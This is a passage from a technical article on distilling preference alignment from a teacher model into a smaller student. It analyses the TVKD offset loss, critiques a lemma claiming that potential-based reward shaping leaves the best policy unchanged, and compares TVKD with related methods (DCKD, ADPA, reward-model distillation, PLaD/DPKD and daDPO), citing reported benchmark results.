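
This is lowest when σ(m − αd) = p, or

m = log( p/(1 − p) ) + αd

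In plain DPO, the best margin is the log-odds of the labels. TVKD adds αd to it. If 70% of raters prefer A, the log-odds are 0.85. With α = 0.7 and d = +0.8, the best margin rises to 1.41, which corresponds to a preference of about 80% for A. With d = −2, it falls to −0.55, or about 37%, so the student learns to favour the answer that most raters rejected. At this α, d must be below −0.58 to reverse a 60% majority and below −3.14 to reverse a 90% majority.

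The student therefore learns a policy for the sum of the reward behind the labels and α times the teacher's value at the end of the answer. This seems to conflict with the claim that the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, use the same kind of loss to deliberately combine two rewards, with the aim of training models that balance several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Starting from a weighted sum of rewards, they derive the DPO loss with an offset equal to the weighted gap in the other rewards, and prove that its solution is the best policy for the sum. They also consider random labels, which carry no information about the answers, so the offset alone determines what the model learns. In TVKD terms, p is then one half and the target is αd.

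An offset can add a second objective to the student's training. In experiments on safety, a harmlessness reward served as the offset while the models trained on pairs labelled for helpfulness. The resulting models balanced the two goals at least as well as models trained by reinforcement learning on the combined reward, and training them took about a third of the computation.

This works because the offset is a difference between two numbers, one for each answer, and so can be absorbed into the answers' rewards. Offsets based on human strength ratings can't always be absorbed. If annotators prefer A to B by 1, B to C by 1 and A to C by 3, no set of scores for the three answers reproduces all the gaps. Khorasani and colleagues prove that known offsets can reveal how noisy the ratings for a prompt are only when the offsets can't be absorbed. TVKD's offsets can always be absorbed, so they can't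 help separate noise from real differences in quality.

### When each pair has only one label

If each pair has only one label, a large enough model can fit every label, and the loss then has no minimum. For any d, −log σ(m − αd) keeps falling as m grows, so continued training pushes every margin towards infinity and every predicted preference towards 100%. The offset αd affects only how quickly each margin grows.

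Once the margin is large, the loss is approximately e^(αd) · e^(−m), so the offset acts like a weight on the pair. With α = 0.7, the weight is 1.75 for d = +0.8 and 0.57 for d = −0.8. To simplify, assume each pair's margin could move independently of the others. By the time plain DPO had raised a margin from 0 to 3 (a 95% preference), TVKD would have raised it to 3.5 (97%) with d = +0.8 and to 2.5 (92%) with d = −0.8. All three margins would still be rising.

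In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) proved that for linear classifiers that can separate the training data perfectly, adding a different offset for each class doesn't change the direction of the final solution, although it can affect early training. Language models aren't linear and TVKD's offsets vary by pair, so the theorem is only a guide. But DPO does show the unbounded growth that the theorem assumes. In *Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) report that DPO's implicit rewards tend to overfit and grow towards infinity.

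In practice, developers stop training long before that point. Training the teacher for two epochs (passes over the data) on about 7,000 pairs, in batches of 128, takes about a hundred updates. The model also uses the same parameters for every pair, so conflicting labels on similar pairs act somewhat like disagreement among raters on a single pair. An offset can therefore have a lasting effect on a model trained with one label per pair.

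Work on answer length found that an offset in the preference loss changed the finished model as well as the speed of training. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) derived the offset from a penalty on each answer's length and interpreted it as a separate learning rate for each pair. Without the offset, their DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the training data, but with it the answers stayed much closer in length to those of the model before preference training.

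### The training recipe

Kwon and colleagues train in four stages:

1. Fine-tune both models on good answers. They used about 10,000 instructions with high-quality responses, for 3 epochs with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128.
2. Train the teacher with DPO on the preference pairs, with β = 0.05, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 128, for 2 epochs.
3. Run the teacher once over both answers in every pair and store its values.
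4. Train the student with the TVKD loss, and use a separate reward model to choose the best checkpoint.

For the last stage, they tried α at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5, and β at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and got the best results with α = 0.7 and β = 2. They don't report the student's learning rate or number of epochs. It's also unclear whether the running time of 2.5 to 3 hours on four RTX 4090 cards includes training the teacher.

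The change to an existing DPO program is very small. After loading the two stored values for each pair, it needs only these lines:

```
offset = alpha * (value_end_preferred - value_end_rejected)
loss = -logsigmoid(margin - offset)
```

Tuning β is harder than tuning α, because the published formulas use the same β for the student's loss and the teacher's soft value. Changing it alters the teacher's values, how freely the student can move away from the reference model, and the relative strength of the offset. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that, in plain DPO, β also changes the size of the updates. In experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, the first gradient grew in proportion to β, to within about 2%, over a twentyfold range. At a fixed learning rate, the model moved furthest from the reference at an intermediate β, not at the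 smallest one, as the usual account predicts. Optimizers that adapt their step size, such as AdamW, hide part of this effect.

Any function of the state can serve as a potential, so the derivation holds even if the two uses of β have different values. Fixing the teacher's temperature before tuning the student's β would make the results easier to interpret.

### Checking an implementation

A faulty version of TVKD can train smoothly and still produce a plausible model, because the underlying DPO loss does most of the work. Several checks take only a few minutes:

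- **Setting α to zero.** The losses should match those of ordinary DPO on the same batch.
- **The first losses.** With a reference model, every margin starts at zero, so a pair's loss should be log(1 + e^(αd)). For α = 0.7 this is 1.01 when d = +0.8 and 0.45 when d = −0.8. If every pair starts at 0.69, d is zero everywhere. The program may have set the final value to zero, or computed it at β = 1 from normalized log-probabilities.
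- **The sign.** Pairs with positive d should start with gradient weights above one half. Weights below one half mean that the program adds the offset to the margin instead of subtracting it.
- **The sum.** If the program adds up shaping terms token by token, the total for each answer should equal the last value minus the value at the prompt. A mismatch usually means that the sum includes padding or is off by one position.
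- **Truncated answers.** Cutting long answers to a maximum length moves the "end" to an arbitrary point in the middle of the text, and d then compares two unlike states.
- **Numerical precision.** Soft values can easily be between 16 and 32, where neighbouring numbers in the common 16-bit format bfloat16 are 0.125 apart. Rounding can then swamp a small d, so the values need 32-bit precision.
- **The size of the offset.** If αd is often above 5 or below −5, most pairs start with a weight close to one or zero, and the teacher largely decides which labels count.

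Training loss is a poor way to compare settings. In the worked example it was highest when the teacher agreed with the label, so a higher average loss may reflect only a larger offset. Kruzhilov found that plain DPO runs with nearly identical loss curves could differ several-fold in their distance from the reference model. It is safer to compare the student's log-ratios, its distance from the reference model, and the quality of its answers on new prompts.

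## Whether the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

A student trained with TVKD learns a policy for both the reward behind the preference labels and the teacher's value at the end of the answer. Kwon and colleagues offer a proof that the teacher's term leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof overlooks a condition on the terminal potential. For preference pairs, meeting that condition would remove the teacher's influence altogether.

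### The lemma and its proof

Kwon and colleagues claim in Lemma 2 of their paper that adding the teacher's shaping term to the reward implied by the preference data does not change the optimal policies of the decision process for text. The term for each token is V_T(next state) − V_T(s). Multiplying V_T by α does not affect the argument, because the product is still a potential.

The proof uses a general potential, Φ, and has four steps:

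1. Adding up the shaped rewards over an answer gives the original return plus Φ(final state) − Φ(prompt), because all the other potentials cancel.
2. This extra amount depends only on the first and last states, and not on the actions.
3. The value of action a in state s therefore changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) + Φ(next state) − Φ(s).
4. The actions in each state keep their ranking, so the best policy stays the same.

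Step 1 is correct. Step 2 fails for text because each answer ends in its own state, determined entirely by its tokens. It would hold for a task with a single end state, such as a maze with one exit.

Step 3 counts only one shaping term. An action value covers all the rewards that follow, so the later shaping terms belong in it too. Including them replaces Φ(next state) with the expected potential of the final state:

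shaped Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + expected Φ(final state) − Φ(s)

Step 4 doesn't follow even from the published version of step 3, because the next state depends on the action. Suppose one token has an action value of 2.0 and leads to a state with a potential of 0, while a second has an action value of 1.5 and leads to a state with a potential of 1. Under the published formula, the second token scores higher, 2.5 to 2.0.

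If Φ is zero for every final state, the middle term of the corrected formula disappears. All the action values in a state then change by the same amount, −Φ(s), so their ranking stays the same and the lemma holds.

### Potentials at the end of an episode

This problem was already known in reinforcement learning. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which a learner can move from a state with a potential of 0 to either of two end states, and shaping makes it prefer the wrong one.

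| | Better end state | Worse end state |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 100 | 0 |
| Potential | 10 | 1000 |
| Shaped reward with discount factor γ | 100 + 10γ | 1000γ |
| Shaped reward without discounting | 110 | 1000 |

The worse end state scores higher when 1000γ exceeds 100 + 10γ, which happens for any discount factor γ above 10/99, or about 0.10. Text generation has no discounting (γ = 1), so the worse state would score 1000 and the better one 110.

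Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that entering a state adds its potential to the reward and the next step subtracts it. If the episode stops before that next step, the learner keeps the whole amount. In an endless task with discounting, a learner that stayed in the worse state, whose potential is 1000, would lose (1 − γ) × 1000 at every later step. Once discounted, those losses add up to exactly what it gained on entry.

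Grześ (2017) shows that after N steps, shaping has changed the return by γ^N Φ(final state) − Φ(first state). The second term doesn't affect which policy is best, because no action changes it. Removing the first term requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode stops, even if a time limit cuts it off in an otherwise ordinary state. In 2010 Grześ had proposed setting only the last shaping reward to zero, but the return then still includes the potential of the state just before the end. For tasks without discounting, the 2017 paper also shows that the terminal potential can be nonzero, as long as it is the same in every end state.

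The condition also covers processes in which each state contains the whole history, as in text. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) proves that shaping preserves the best actions of language-model agents in such processes. The potential may depend on the whole history, but it must be zero at the terminal state, and the shaping must use the same discount factor as the task. So a valid version of Lemma 2 exists for text, and the difficulty comes from combining it with preference pairs.

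### Either no effect or no guarantee

Neither Grześ nor Kwon and colleagues apply the terminal condition to preference pairs, but doing so takes only a few lines. Φ(y) denotes the potential of a complete answer y.

If Φ(y) has the same value for every answer to a prompt, the best policy stays the same. But the offset is then zero for every pair, so TVKD reduces to DPO and even a perfect teacher would have no effect on the student.

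If Φ(y) differs between answers, the teacher affects the loss, but αΦ(y) acts as an extra reward for the complete answer and can change the best policy. Invariance is guaranteed only when Φ(y) is the same for every answer, and the teacher then has no effect on the loss.

The table uses the toy language from the first section to show how much the policy can change. It lists probabilities under the best policy with an entropy reward, for α = β = 1, a potential of 0 at the prompt, and invented terminal potentials.

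| Answer | Original return | Terminal potential | Return with shaping | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 1 | 3 | 53% | 24% |
| AB | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7% | 3% |
| BA | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20% | 64% |
| BB | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20% | 9% |

The shaping terms have exactly the form that Lemma 2 requires, yet the best answer changes from AA to BA.

A smaller difference in potentials might leave AA on top. According to Wu and colleagues, a learner that always takes the best action still chooses optimally if the extra rewards change every action value by less than half the gap between the best action and the next best. This protects only the top choice, but a language model samples from its probabilities. With an entropy reward or a reference model, shaping multiplies each answer's probability under the best policy by exp(αΦ(y)/β) before rescaling, so any difference in Φ(y)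 between answers changes the policy at least a little.

TVKD almost certainly lacks the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Kwon and colleagues include a terminal value from the teacher in the student's margin, and they report that the student's scores rose and fell as they varied α. Varying α would have had no effect if the terminal potential were constant.

Changing the description of the process doesn't avoid the problem. If every answer moved to a single shared "finished" state after the end marker, the 1999 theorem would apply, but that state would have only one potential, so the teacher's term would cancel from every pair.

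### State-dependent and action-dependent terms

Kwon and colleagues use the same theory to explain why they chose a state value over simpler signals from the teacher. In Corollary 2.1 they consider adding the teacher's log-probability or logit for each token to the reward. They conclude that because both depend on the action as well as the state, the added terms don't cancel when summed over an answer and may change the best policy. Their proof assumes that such a term isn't a difference of potentials.

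For text, that assumption is never true. Each state has only one history, so for any extra token reward, one can define a state's potential as the sum of the rewards on the way to it. Suppose the teacher's log-probabilities for three tokens are −0.2, −1.5 and −0.3. The potential is then 0 at the prompt and −0.2, −1.7 and −2.0 after the three tokens, and the differences between successive potentials are the original log-probabilities.

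Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, describe a similar case in an abstract process with two endless branches, where at most one path connects any two states. Every reward in this process is a difference of potentials, but most would favour one branch and so could change the best policy. A potential difference is therefore not enough to guarantee that the best policy stays the same. In their discounted setting, the potential must also be bounded, and in text it must also be constant across complete answers.

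A simpler test gives the same result without using potentials. An extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged under all possible preferences only if it adds up to the same total for every complete answer to a prompt. If the totals are equal, the gaps between answers don't change. If the totals for two answers differ by 0.5, the extra reward changes which answer is best under preferences where the one with the lower total is better by 0.2 and all other answers are far worse. Jenner and colleagues prove a version of this test for endless tasks with discounting.

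Shaping with the teacher's log-probabilities can change the best policy, as Kwon and colleagues say, because they add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. Using the changes in the teacher's soft value can also change it, because their total depends on the final value, which varies from answer to answer.

The two signals do reward different things:

- **Log-probabilities.** The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by π_T(y|x)^(α/β), where π_T is the teacher's policy. This favours answers the teacher would write itself. It also tends to favour short ones, since every extra token lowers the total.
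- **Soft values.** The factor is exp(αV_T(y)/β), which depends on a single reading at the end of the answer and has no built-in preference for fewer tokens.

Kwon and colleagues trained better students with the soft value than with log-probabilities or logits. Differences like these may explain that result, but policy invariance can't, because none of the three signals has it.

### What the method can do without invariance

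TVKD can still be a good method even though the proof fails. Kwon and colleagues want the student to learn from the teacher how much better the preferred answer is, and it can't learn this from a term that leaves the best policy unchanged. In DPO, the student's policy determines its implicit reward gaps, so a signal that changes the gaps must also change the policy. The other losses with an offset don't rely on invariance either, and Amini and colleagues still saw gains on sentiment and toxicity. It would be more accurate to describe TVKD as an offset loss that uses the teacher's final value as a soft label.

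In the most favourable case, the teacher's final value is linear in the true reward: V_T(y) = c · r(x, y) plus a constant, with c > 0. The student's combined reward is then (1 + αc) times the true reward, plus a constant. The order of the answers stays the same, but the student favours the better ones more strongly, as it would with a smaller β. With α = 0.7 and c = 1, this is equivalent to dividing β by 1.7. A teacher that had learned the preferences well might come close to this case if its value came from DPO log-ratios. There is less reason to expect this with raw logits, because nothing in training ties their overall level to the reward.

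Lemma 2 is also the wrong basis for judging a small student, because it concerns the best possible policy, which a model could reach only with unlimited capacity and data. A model with a billion parameters can't represent that policy, a few thousand pairs can't identify it, and with one label per pair the loss may not have a minimum. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that training can end at a suboptimal policy despite the lemma. By the same reasoning, a shift in the theoretical optimum doesn't mean that the trained student gets worse. If the labels are noisy and the teacher is good, the shifted optimum could be closer to what people want.

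Without true invariance, the method loses its protection against a bad teacher. If the shaping were truly invariant, a misleading potential could slow the student down but would not change the goal of training. Kwon and colleagues treat bad value estimates as a problem of training dynamics, but without invariance, a bad estimate becomes part of the goal, and more data or longer training won't remove it.

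Because α sets the weight of a second objective, developers should choose it by testing students against human preferences held out from training. A developer who wants the teacher's help only at the start could lower α to zero during training, which would make the last stage plain DPO. Kwon and colleagues don't test this, and the earlier shaping would still affect the student somewhat if training stopped soon after α reached zero.

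### Shaping on sampled answers

Shaping with a terminal potential of zero is useful when the student trains on answers it generates itself. Typically, the student writes an answer, receives a reward and then makes each token in the answer more or less likely, weighting each token's update by the sum of the rewards from that token onward. These sums start at different points in the answer, so the potentials don't all cancel.

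In one example, a three-token answer earns a reward of 1 at the end. The potential, an estimate of the chance of success, is 0.5 at the prompt, 0.8 after the first token, 0.3 after the second and 0 once the answer is complete.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential before the token | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Weight without shaping | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight with shaping, counting all later rewards | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
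| Weight with shaping, counting only the token's own reward | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

In the third row, each weight is the final reward minus the potential before the token. The potential serves as a baseline, so the weight is positive when the answer turned out better than expected from that point. The potential doesn't depend on which token the student picks next, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update. An accurate potential makes individual updates less noisy.

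An inaccurate baseline can have the opposite effect. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the teacher's raw soft values are around 20, every token in every answer gets a weight near −19 or −20. The updates are still correct on average, but they may be too noisy to be useful. Anyone using a teacher's values this way would first have to put them on the same scale as the rewards.

Müller and Kudenko found a related problem in learners that store an estimate for every action. In a 25-by-25 grid world, they used the exact optimal value as the potential, which gives every optimal action a shaped reward of zero and every other action less. Learners whose estimates all started at 0 or 0.01 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. So even a perfect potential may help little if its level doesn't suit the learner's starting estimates.

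The weights in the last row of the table assign credit more precisely. The second token gets a negative weight, although the answer succeeded, because the chance of success fell from 0.8 to 0.3. But this precision depends on the potential being accurate. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) studies this trade-off with a learner that looks k steps ahead in the shaped task and ignores everything later. If the potential is the exact optimal value, k = 1 is enough, so the learner only has to pick the action with the best immediate shaped reward.

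With an imperfect potential, looking only one step ahead can lead to a poor policy. Sun and colleagues construct an example with two rows of states, where each state has a cost of 0 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row. The estimated future cost is slightly more than 0.5 in the top row and slightly less than 0.5 in the bottom row, although the true values are 0 and 1. A learner that looks one step ahead (k = 1) moves to the bottom row and stays there forever.

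More generally, they show that if the potential is wrong by ε, the loss from looking one step ahead can be on the order of εγ/(1 − γ), while looking k steps ahead limits it to about εγ^k/(1 − γ^k). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, and ignoring constant factors, the loss is 99 for one step, 9.5 for 10 and 1.5 for 50.

These bounds become infinite without discounting, but a similar argument works for text because answers end. Suppose an answer has at most T tokens and the student always finds the best next k tokens according to the potential. Each block of k tokens then adds at most 2ε to the loss, since the potential may be too high by ε at the chosen state and too low by ε at the best one. The last block adds nothing, because the value of a complete answer is exactly zero. With 500 tokens and ε = 0.1, the total loss is at most 1.8 for blocks of 50 tokens, 0.2 for blocks of 250 and zero for a single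 block covering the whole answer.

Sun and colleagues tested their method on seven simulated control tasks, with 25 random seeds each. They estimated the potential from demonstrations by an already trained policy, so it was only approximate. On the four tasks with continuous actions, learners that looked one step ahead learned very little, and good results required looking ahead about 20% to 30% of the task's length. Shaping over the full length beat the same reinforcement learning algorithm without shaping, even when the potential was far from the true value.

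The theory also fits Manvi and colleagues' results on mathematics problems. Their training signal corresponds to k = 1, and it helped much more when the value estimates were accurate.

The terminal condition is easy to meet when the potential measures something that reaches zero at the end of an answer. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict how much of an answer remains. Each token carries a small fixed negative reward, and the discounted total lies between −1, for a very long continuation, and 0, for a finished answer. They propose using this prediction as a potential. With γ = 0.99 and 100 tokens expected to remain, a token that cuts the expected remainder to 50 would receive a shaping reward of 0.24, and one that raises it to 200 would receive −0.22.

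A complete answer has no tokens left, so its potential is zero, and all answers to one prompt receive the same total from shaping. An ordinary length penalty would instead change which answer is best. Zhang and colleagues propose this shaping but did no reinforcement learning with it. They recommend freezing the length model during training because the guarantee assumes a fixed potential. Grześ cites work showing that a changing potential can also preserve the guarantee under fairly mild conditions, but freezing it is simpler.

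Two details could undo the guarantee in practice:

- **Mismatched discounting.** The length model's shaping term contains γ. Adding it to undiscounted rewards would favour longer answers. With γ = 0.99 and accurate predictions along the way, the mismatch adds about 0.4 to a 100-token answer and 1.1 to a 200-token one.
- **Length limits.** If training cuts answers off at a maximum length, the potential must be zero at the cut. Otherwise the student can gain by reaching the limit in a state with a high potential.

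A developer could use TVKD's teacher in the same way, by setting its value estimate to zero for complete answers and shaping the rewards on the student's own samples. These estimates would then affect individual tokens, and the invariance proof would apply. But the student would have to generate new answers throughout training, each answer would need a reward, and the teacher would have to process all of them.

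## Value shaping compared with other ways of distilling preferences

TVKD uses one number from the teacher for each answer. Other methods use the teacher's probability for every possible next token, its scores for whole answers, or only the text it writes. This choice determines what the student learns and what a developer needs, such as the teacher's logits, a second teacher, newly sampled answers or a shared vocabulary.

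### Log-probability, advantage and value

Under the best policy with an entropy reward, a token's log-probability is

log π(a|s) = ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / β

Subtracting V removes whatever all the possible next tokens in a state have in common. A teacher's log-probabilities therefore compare those tokens with one another but don't measure whether the answer so far is good. V measures how good the state is but doesn't distinguish between the tokens.

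For a teacher trained with DPO, the advantage Q − V equals β log( π_dpo(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ), where π_dpo is the teacher after DPO and π_ref is the teacher before it. The advantage therefore reflects only how preference training changed the teacher's probabilities. The table gives invented probabilities for the word after "Plants make sugar from".

| Next word | Before DPO | After DPO | Log-probability after DPO | Log-ratio |
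|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 60% | 60% | −0.51 | 0 |
| sunlight | 20% | 30% | −1.20 | +0.41 |
| moonlight | 20% | 10% | −2.30 | −0.69 |

A student that copies the log-probabilities will write "water" most often, while one rewarded with the log-ratio moves towards "sunlight". The value is a single number for the state, so it affects this choice only when compared with the values of the states that follow.

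In theory, the last two signals are nearly the same. If all the reward arrives with the last token, every earlier token's advantage is exactly the change in value it causes. In practice, the signals can differ because TVKD computes its value from raw logits, which can all shift by the same constant without changing the token probabilities.

### Copying the teacher's token probabilities

Gao and colleagues developed two methods for small students. The simpler one, Dual-Constrained Knowledge Distillation (DCKD), has the loss

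Loss = L_SFT(y_w) + α( KL_w + KL_l )

L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer. KL_w is the divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token distributions, summed over every position of the preferred answer, and KL_l is the same sum for the rejected answer. Both models must use the same vocabulary, and the teacher must process each answer once. Gao and colleagues stored only the teacher's 50 highest probabilities at each position.

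The two KL terms push the student towards the teacher's policy regardless of which answer is preferred, so swapping the two answers would change only the fine-tuning term. The rejected answer gives the student extra text on which to copy the teacher, including how the teacher continues after a flawed start.

This extra text helped, since without KL_l three students won only 38% to 40% of comparisons with full DCKD on AlpacaEval, where a language model picks the better of two answers to each of 805 instructions. Replacing the DPO teacher with one fine-tuned only on preferred answers lowered MT-Bench scores by 0.21 to 0.46, so copying probabilities does pass on some of what the teacher learned from preferences.

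### Rewarding what preference training changed

The second method, Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment (ADPA), uses the log-ratio:

Loss = L_SFT(y_w) − γ Σ_t Σ_a π(a|s_t) log( π_dpo(a|s_t) / π_ref(a|s_t) )

The states s_t come from an answer that the student wrote before this stage of training. At each state, the loss rewards the student for putting probability on tokens that DPO made more likely in the teacher. ADPA requires a shared vocabulary, one sampled answer per prompt, and the teacher's probabilities from both before and after DPO. The preference labels affect the student only through the teacher's DPO training and the choice of answer for fine-tuning.

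The second term is linear in the student's probabilities, so on its own it is lowest when the student always picks the token with the largest log-ratio. In the example, the student would write "sunlight" every time, although the teacher does so only 30% of the time. A word whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand would have an even higher log-ratio, 4.6. The fine-tuning term and the restriction to the teacher's top 50 tokens both limit this effect. Gao and colleagues found that answer quality rose with γ up to about 3 and then fell.

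The top-50 rule also has a drawback, because it drops tokens that were in the reference teacher's top 50 but not in the DPO teacher's. These may include some of the tokens whose probabilities DPO lowered most, yet the student gets no penalty for them.

ADPA was developed because DPO helped small models so little. DPO raised the MT-Bench score by 0.34 for Mistral-7B but only 0.07 for Danube2-1.8B, and lowered it by 0.02 for Danube3-500M. The next table gives MT-Bench scores for four students, each trained separately on the preference datasets DPO-MIX-7K and HelpSteer2. Each cell lists the scores in that order. ADPA+ applies DCKD and then ADPA.

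| Student | Teacher | Before preference training | DPO | DCKD | ADPA | ADPA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3-500M | Mistral-7B | 2.54 | 2.52 / 2.52 | 2.67 / 2.60 | 2.56 / 2.70 | 2.75 / 2.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.29 | 3.40 / 3.38 | 3.50 / 3.44 | 3.88 / 3.62 | 4.02 / 3.99 |
| Danube2-1.8B | Mistral-7B | 3.80 | 3.87 / 3.90 | 4.09 / 4.05 | 4.12 / 4.04 | 4.40 / 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | 4.26 | 4.29 / 4.51 | 4.96 / 4.41 | 4.53 / 4.40 | 5.08 / 4.86 |

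ADPA+ scored highest of these methods in all eight comparisons, though it also trains the student in two stages instead of one. ADPA alone beat DCKD in only four of the eight, and its results were most favorable with Llama-3.2-1B, the student in the paper's main table. ADPA did better on AlpacaEval, where its students beat DCKD students in all but one case and DPO students won between 28.7% and 40.3% of comparisons against them. None of these scores has error bars.

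On a set of academic benchmarks, the Llama-3.2-1B student trained on DPO-MIX-7K averaged 43.4% with ADPA and 42.7% with DPO. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 6.8% before preference training to 5.3%.

Removing the reference teacher leaves a loss that rewards the student for writing whatever the DPO teacher finds likely, which in the example is "water". The scores on DPO-MIX-7K fell in every case Gao and colleagues tested:

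| Student | MT-Bench with reference teacher | MT-Bench without | Win rate against full ADPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3-500M | 2.56 | 2.43 | 31.6% |
| Danube2-1.8B | 4.12 | 3.78 | 36.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.53 | 4.45 | 46.2% |

The loss in win rate is smallest for the student closest in size to its teacher. With only three pairs of models, this could be chance, but it would make sense if more of a smaller student's training is wasted on copying teacher habits unrelated to preferences.

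Using the same log-ratios as rewards in PPO worked less well than ADPA. Students rewarded at each token won 40.0% of comparisons with ADPA, and those rewarded once per answer won 27.7%. PPO learns only from the tokens it samples, whereas ADPA scores every stored token at each position.

The source of the states mattered too. When Gao and colleagues replaced Danube2-1.8B's own answers, the win rate against standard ADPA was 30.6% with preferred answers, 30.5% with the teacher's answers and 49.1% with rejected answers. They attribute the advantage of the student's own answers to the match between training and later use, but that doesn't explain why rejected answers did almost as well. Perhaps the student's answers and the rejected ones both contain the kind of mistakes that the log-ratios can correct. If the result holds for other students, developers could run ADPA on an existing preference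 dataset without sampling any answers.

### Matching reward differences

*Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation* replaces the label with scores from an explicit reward model. For any two answers to a prompt, the loss is the squared difference between the student's margin and the gap in reward:

Loss = ( margin − [ r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) ] )²

Reward-model distillation trains the student's margin between two answers to match the gap between their reward scores. If the gap is 1.2, training raises a margin of 0.3 and lowers a margin of 2. DPO and TVKD use one label per pair and only push the margin up. Reward-model distillation needs no labels, and the reward model can have any size or tokenizer because it supplies only one score per answer. If the pairs are varied enough, minimizing the distillation loss gives the same policy as reinforcement learning on the same rewards.

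The argument for a finite target is that DPO, which has none, can move nearly all the probability to text that appears nowhere in the data. Fisch and colleagues consider a dataset in which no answer appears in two pairs and a model that can adjust each answer's probability freely. Any policy that gives the rejected answers zero probability and the preferred ones some probability, however small, then minimizes the DPO loss. A larger β slows the drift towards such policies but doesn't change which policies minimize the loss. TVKD has the same weakness, whatever the offset.

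A student that matches one reward model also learns its errors. To limit these errors, the same work trains the student against a family of plausible reward models and maximizes the improvement under the least favourable one, which amounts to adding a KL penalty. This version performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and clearly better on biased data. But in Gao and colleagues' reruns, reward-model distillation beat DPO on MT-Bench in only three of eight comparisons, and by at most 0.06.

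### Preferring the teacher's answers to the student's

A developer who sees only the teacher's text can still build preference pairs from it. PLaD and DPKD, both from 2024, treat the teacher's answer as preferred and the student's as rejected. The basic method trains the student with DPO on these pairs and needs no human labels, logits or shared vocabulary. According to Kwon and colleagues, DPKD replaces DPO's reference term with a KL divergence from the teacher.

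At first sight this is preference learning, but its target is closely related to imitation. Suppose the teacher π_T and the original student π_S each write one answer, and the two answers are A and B. The odds that A came from the teacher are π_T(A)π_S(B) to π_T(B)π_S(A). DPO's best margin is the logarithm of these odds, so with π_S as the reference model the best policy is proportional to

π_S(y) · ( π_T(y)/π_S(y) )^(1/β)

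At β = 1, this target is exactly the teacher's policy. At β = 0.1, an answer that the teacher writes twice as often as the student becomes about a thousand times as likely, before rescaling. A small β exaggerates every difference between the two models, including style and length. Limited data and early stopping keep real students well short of the target.

Gao and colleagues included PLaD and DPKD in their comparison but ran them on the datasets' labelled pairs, so the scores don't show how the methods perform as designed. On DPO-MIX-7K, DPKD scored 4.34 with Danube2-1.8B, higher than both DCKD and ADPA, but only 3.29 with Llama-3.2-1B, lower than DPO.

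Cai and colleagues found that smaller models' failures work better as rejected answers than the student's own failures. Their students were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers first trained each student on about 76,000 correct programs by GPT-4o, then applied DPO on about 24,000 further problems. They varied only the source of the rejected programs, all of which failed at least one test.

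Training with rejected answers from a smaller, frozen model worked better than training with the student's own failures in all 18 combinations. For the 14B student, rejected answers from a 3B model gave scores 3.1 points higher on programming and 1.9 points higher on mathematics than those from the original 14B model. Gradually replacing the 14B model's failures with a 1B model's raised the programming score from 59.7% to 63.3%. Generating the smaller models' answers took 1% to 50% of the computation.

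In control experiments, gibberish of the same length added little over further fine-tuning on the correct programs, except for the 7B student. Rejected programs from unrelated problems and programs with shuffled tokens both did better than gibberish at every student size, so part of the benefit comes from text that merely looks like code.

The rejected answer's probability under the reference model also matters. When Cai and colleagues chose the rejected answer among eight candidates from the same 1.5B model, picking unlikely ones gave 63.1% and picking likely ones gave 61.9%. A high-probability wrong answer often shares most of its features with the correct one, which leaves DPO less to contrast. These experiments cover only tasks with checkable answers, so the results may not carry over to open-ended preferences.

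### Putting the teacher's probabilities inside the DPO loss

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *daDPO*, start from DPO's objective and add a second penalty for differing from the teacher. The weights β₁ and β₂ apply to the student's reference model and the teacher. The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(β₁/(β₁+β₂)) · π_T(y|x)^(β₂/(β₁+β₂)) · exp( r(x, y)/(β₁+β₂) )

Their loss looks unlike TVKD's, but rearranging it gives the same form:

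Loss = −log σ( margin − β₂g )

g = log[ π_T(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − log[ π_T(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ]

The margin uses β = β₁ + β₂. So daDPO is another loss with a fixed offset for each pair, and it differs from TVKD only in the number it takes from the teacher. Since g depends on the probabilities of whole answers, it has no arbitrary level, and the two models can use different tokenizers. But g can be large. If the teacher's log-probabilities for the two answers are −60 and −95 and the reference model's are −100 and −110, g is 25. The offset is then 0.25 at β₂ = 0.01 and 25 at β₂ = 1, and with an offset of 25 the pair starts with nearly full weight.

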